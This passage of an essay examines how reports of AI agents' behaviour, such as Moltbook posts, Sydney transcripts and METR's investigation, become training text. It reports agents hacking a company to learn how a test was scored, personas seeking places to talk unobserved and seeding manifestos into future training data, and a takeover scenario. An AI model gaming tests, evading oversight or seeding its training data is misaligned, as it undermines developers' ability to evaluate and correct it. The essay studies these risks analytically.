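Selective reporting can make rare remarks look typical. By the end of January, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Even at a hypothetical rate of one threat against humans per ten thousand posts, people would have had about four new threats to share every day. Voting on the site also concentrated attention on a small share of posts. Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

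Companies can also withhold unflattering material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent inquiry conducted on very restrictive terms. Company-approved records could therefore contain too few hostile remarks to be representative, whereas screenshots probably overrepresent them.

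### How incidents become training text

Reports of what one chatbot said become part of the text that later chatbots learn from. Roose's transcript went online in February 2023, followed by news stories, jokes and essays, and developers who collected web pages after that could easily have included them. A later model may have learned about Sydney as a real AI that wanted to be free. This could influence the model more than a novel would, if models treat news as better evidence of what AIs are like. One of Lopez's commenters saw Sydney as a probable ancestor of the awakened personas. It is hard to say whether those personas took anything from Sydney specifically, since both could have drawn on the same older fiction.

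Lopez reports that many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to get the Spiral into the training data for the next generation of models, and she recommends that developers leave such text out. The personas may already have spread to other sites. Another commenter noticed that a Moltbook account signed its posts with the alchemical symbol for fire, a favourite of the awakened personas. The account argued that agents needed somewhere to talk unobserved. A model could have learned the symbol from older posts, or an owner could have put it in the agent's instructions.

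Brach and colleagues tested how training on Moltbook posts affects a model by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on either those posts or the same amount of text from Reddit. With the strongest training, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after Moltbook and to 21.4% after Reddit. The similar drops suggest that most of the damage was not specific to posts written by machines. Both kinds of text also lowered the scores another model gave for good conduct, but not consistently.

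They did not measure how the models regarded humans. The posts might have more effect there, because text in which an AI talks about people in its own voice used to be scarce outside fiction. Moltbook added more than two million posts and comments in twelve days. Many were presumably written by people or about cryptocurrency, but in a good number of them agents chatted about "my human". Depending on which posts developers keep in training data, later models could learn that AIs plot against people, or that AIs mostly grumble about people and get on with their work.

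How people retell the attack matters as much as the attack itself. A model trained on METR's report would learn about agents that hacked a company to find out how a test was scored. In her essay on the same attack, Cotra warns that a future "rogue swarm" could take over an AI company and then seize power from governments. Her warning is reasonable, but it describes AIs as a group with interests of its own, and people will probably repeat it more widely than the details of the scorer. Those who retell the attack from memory may mention the swarm and leave out the scorer, much as the introduction to Butler's letter described his kindly machines as hostile.
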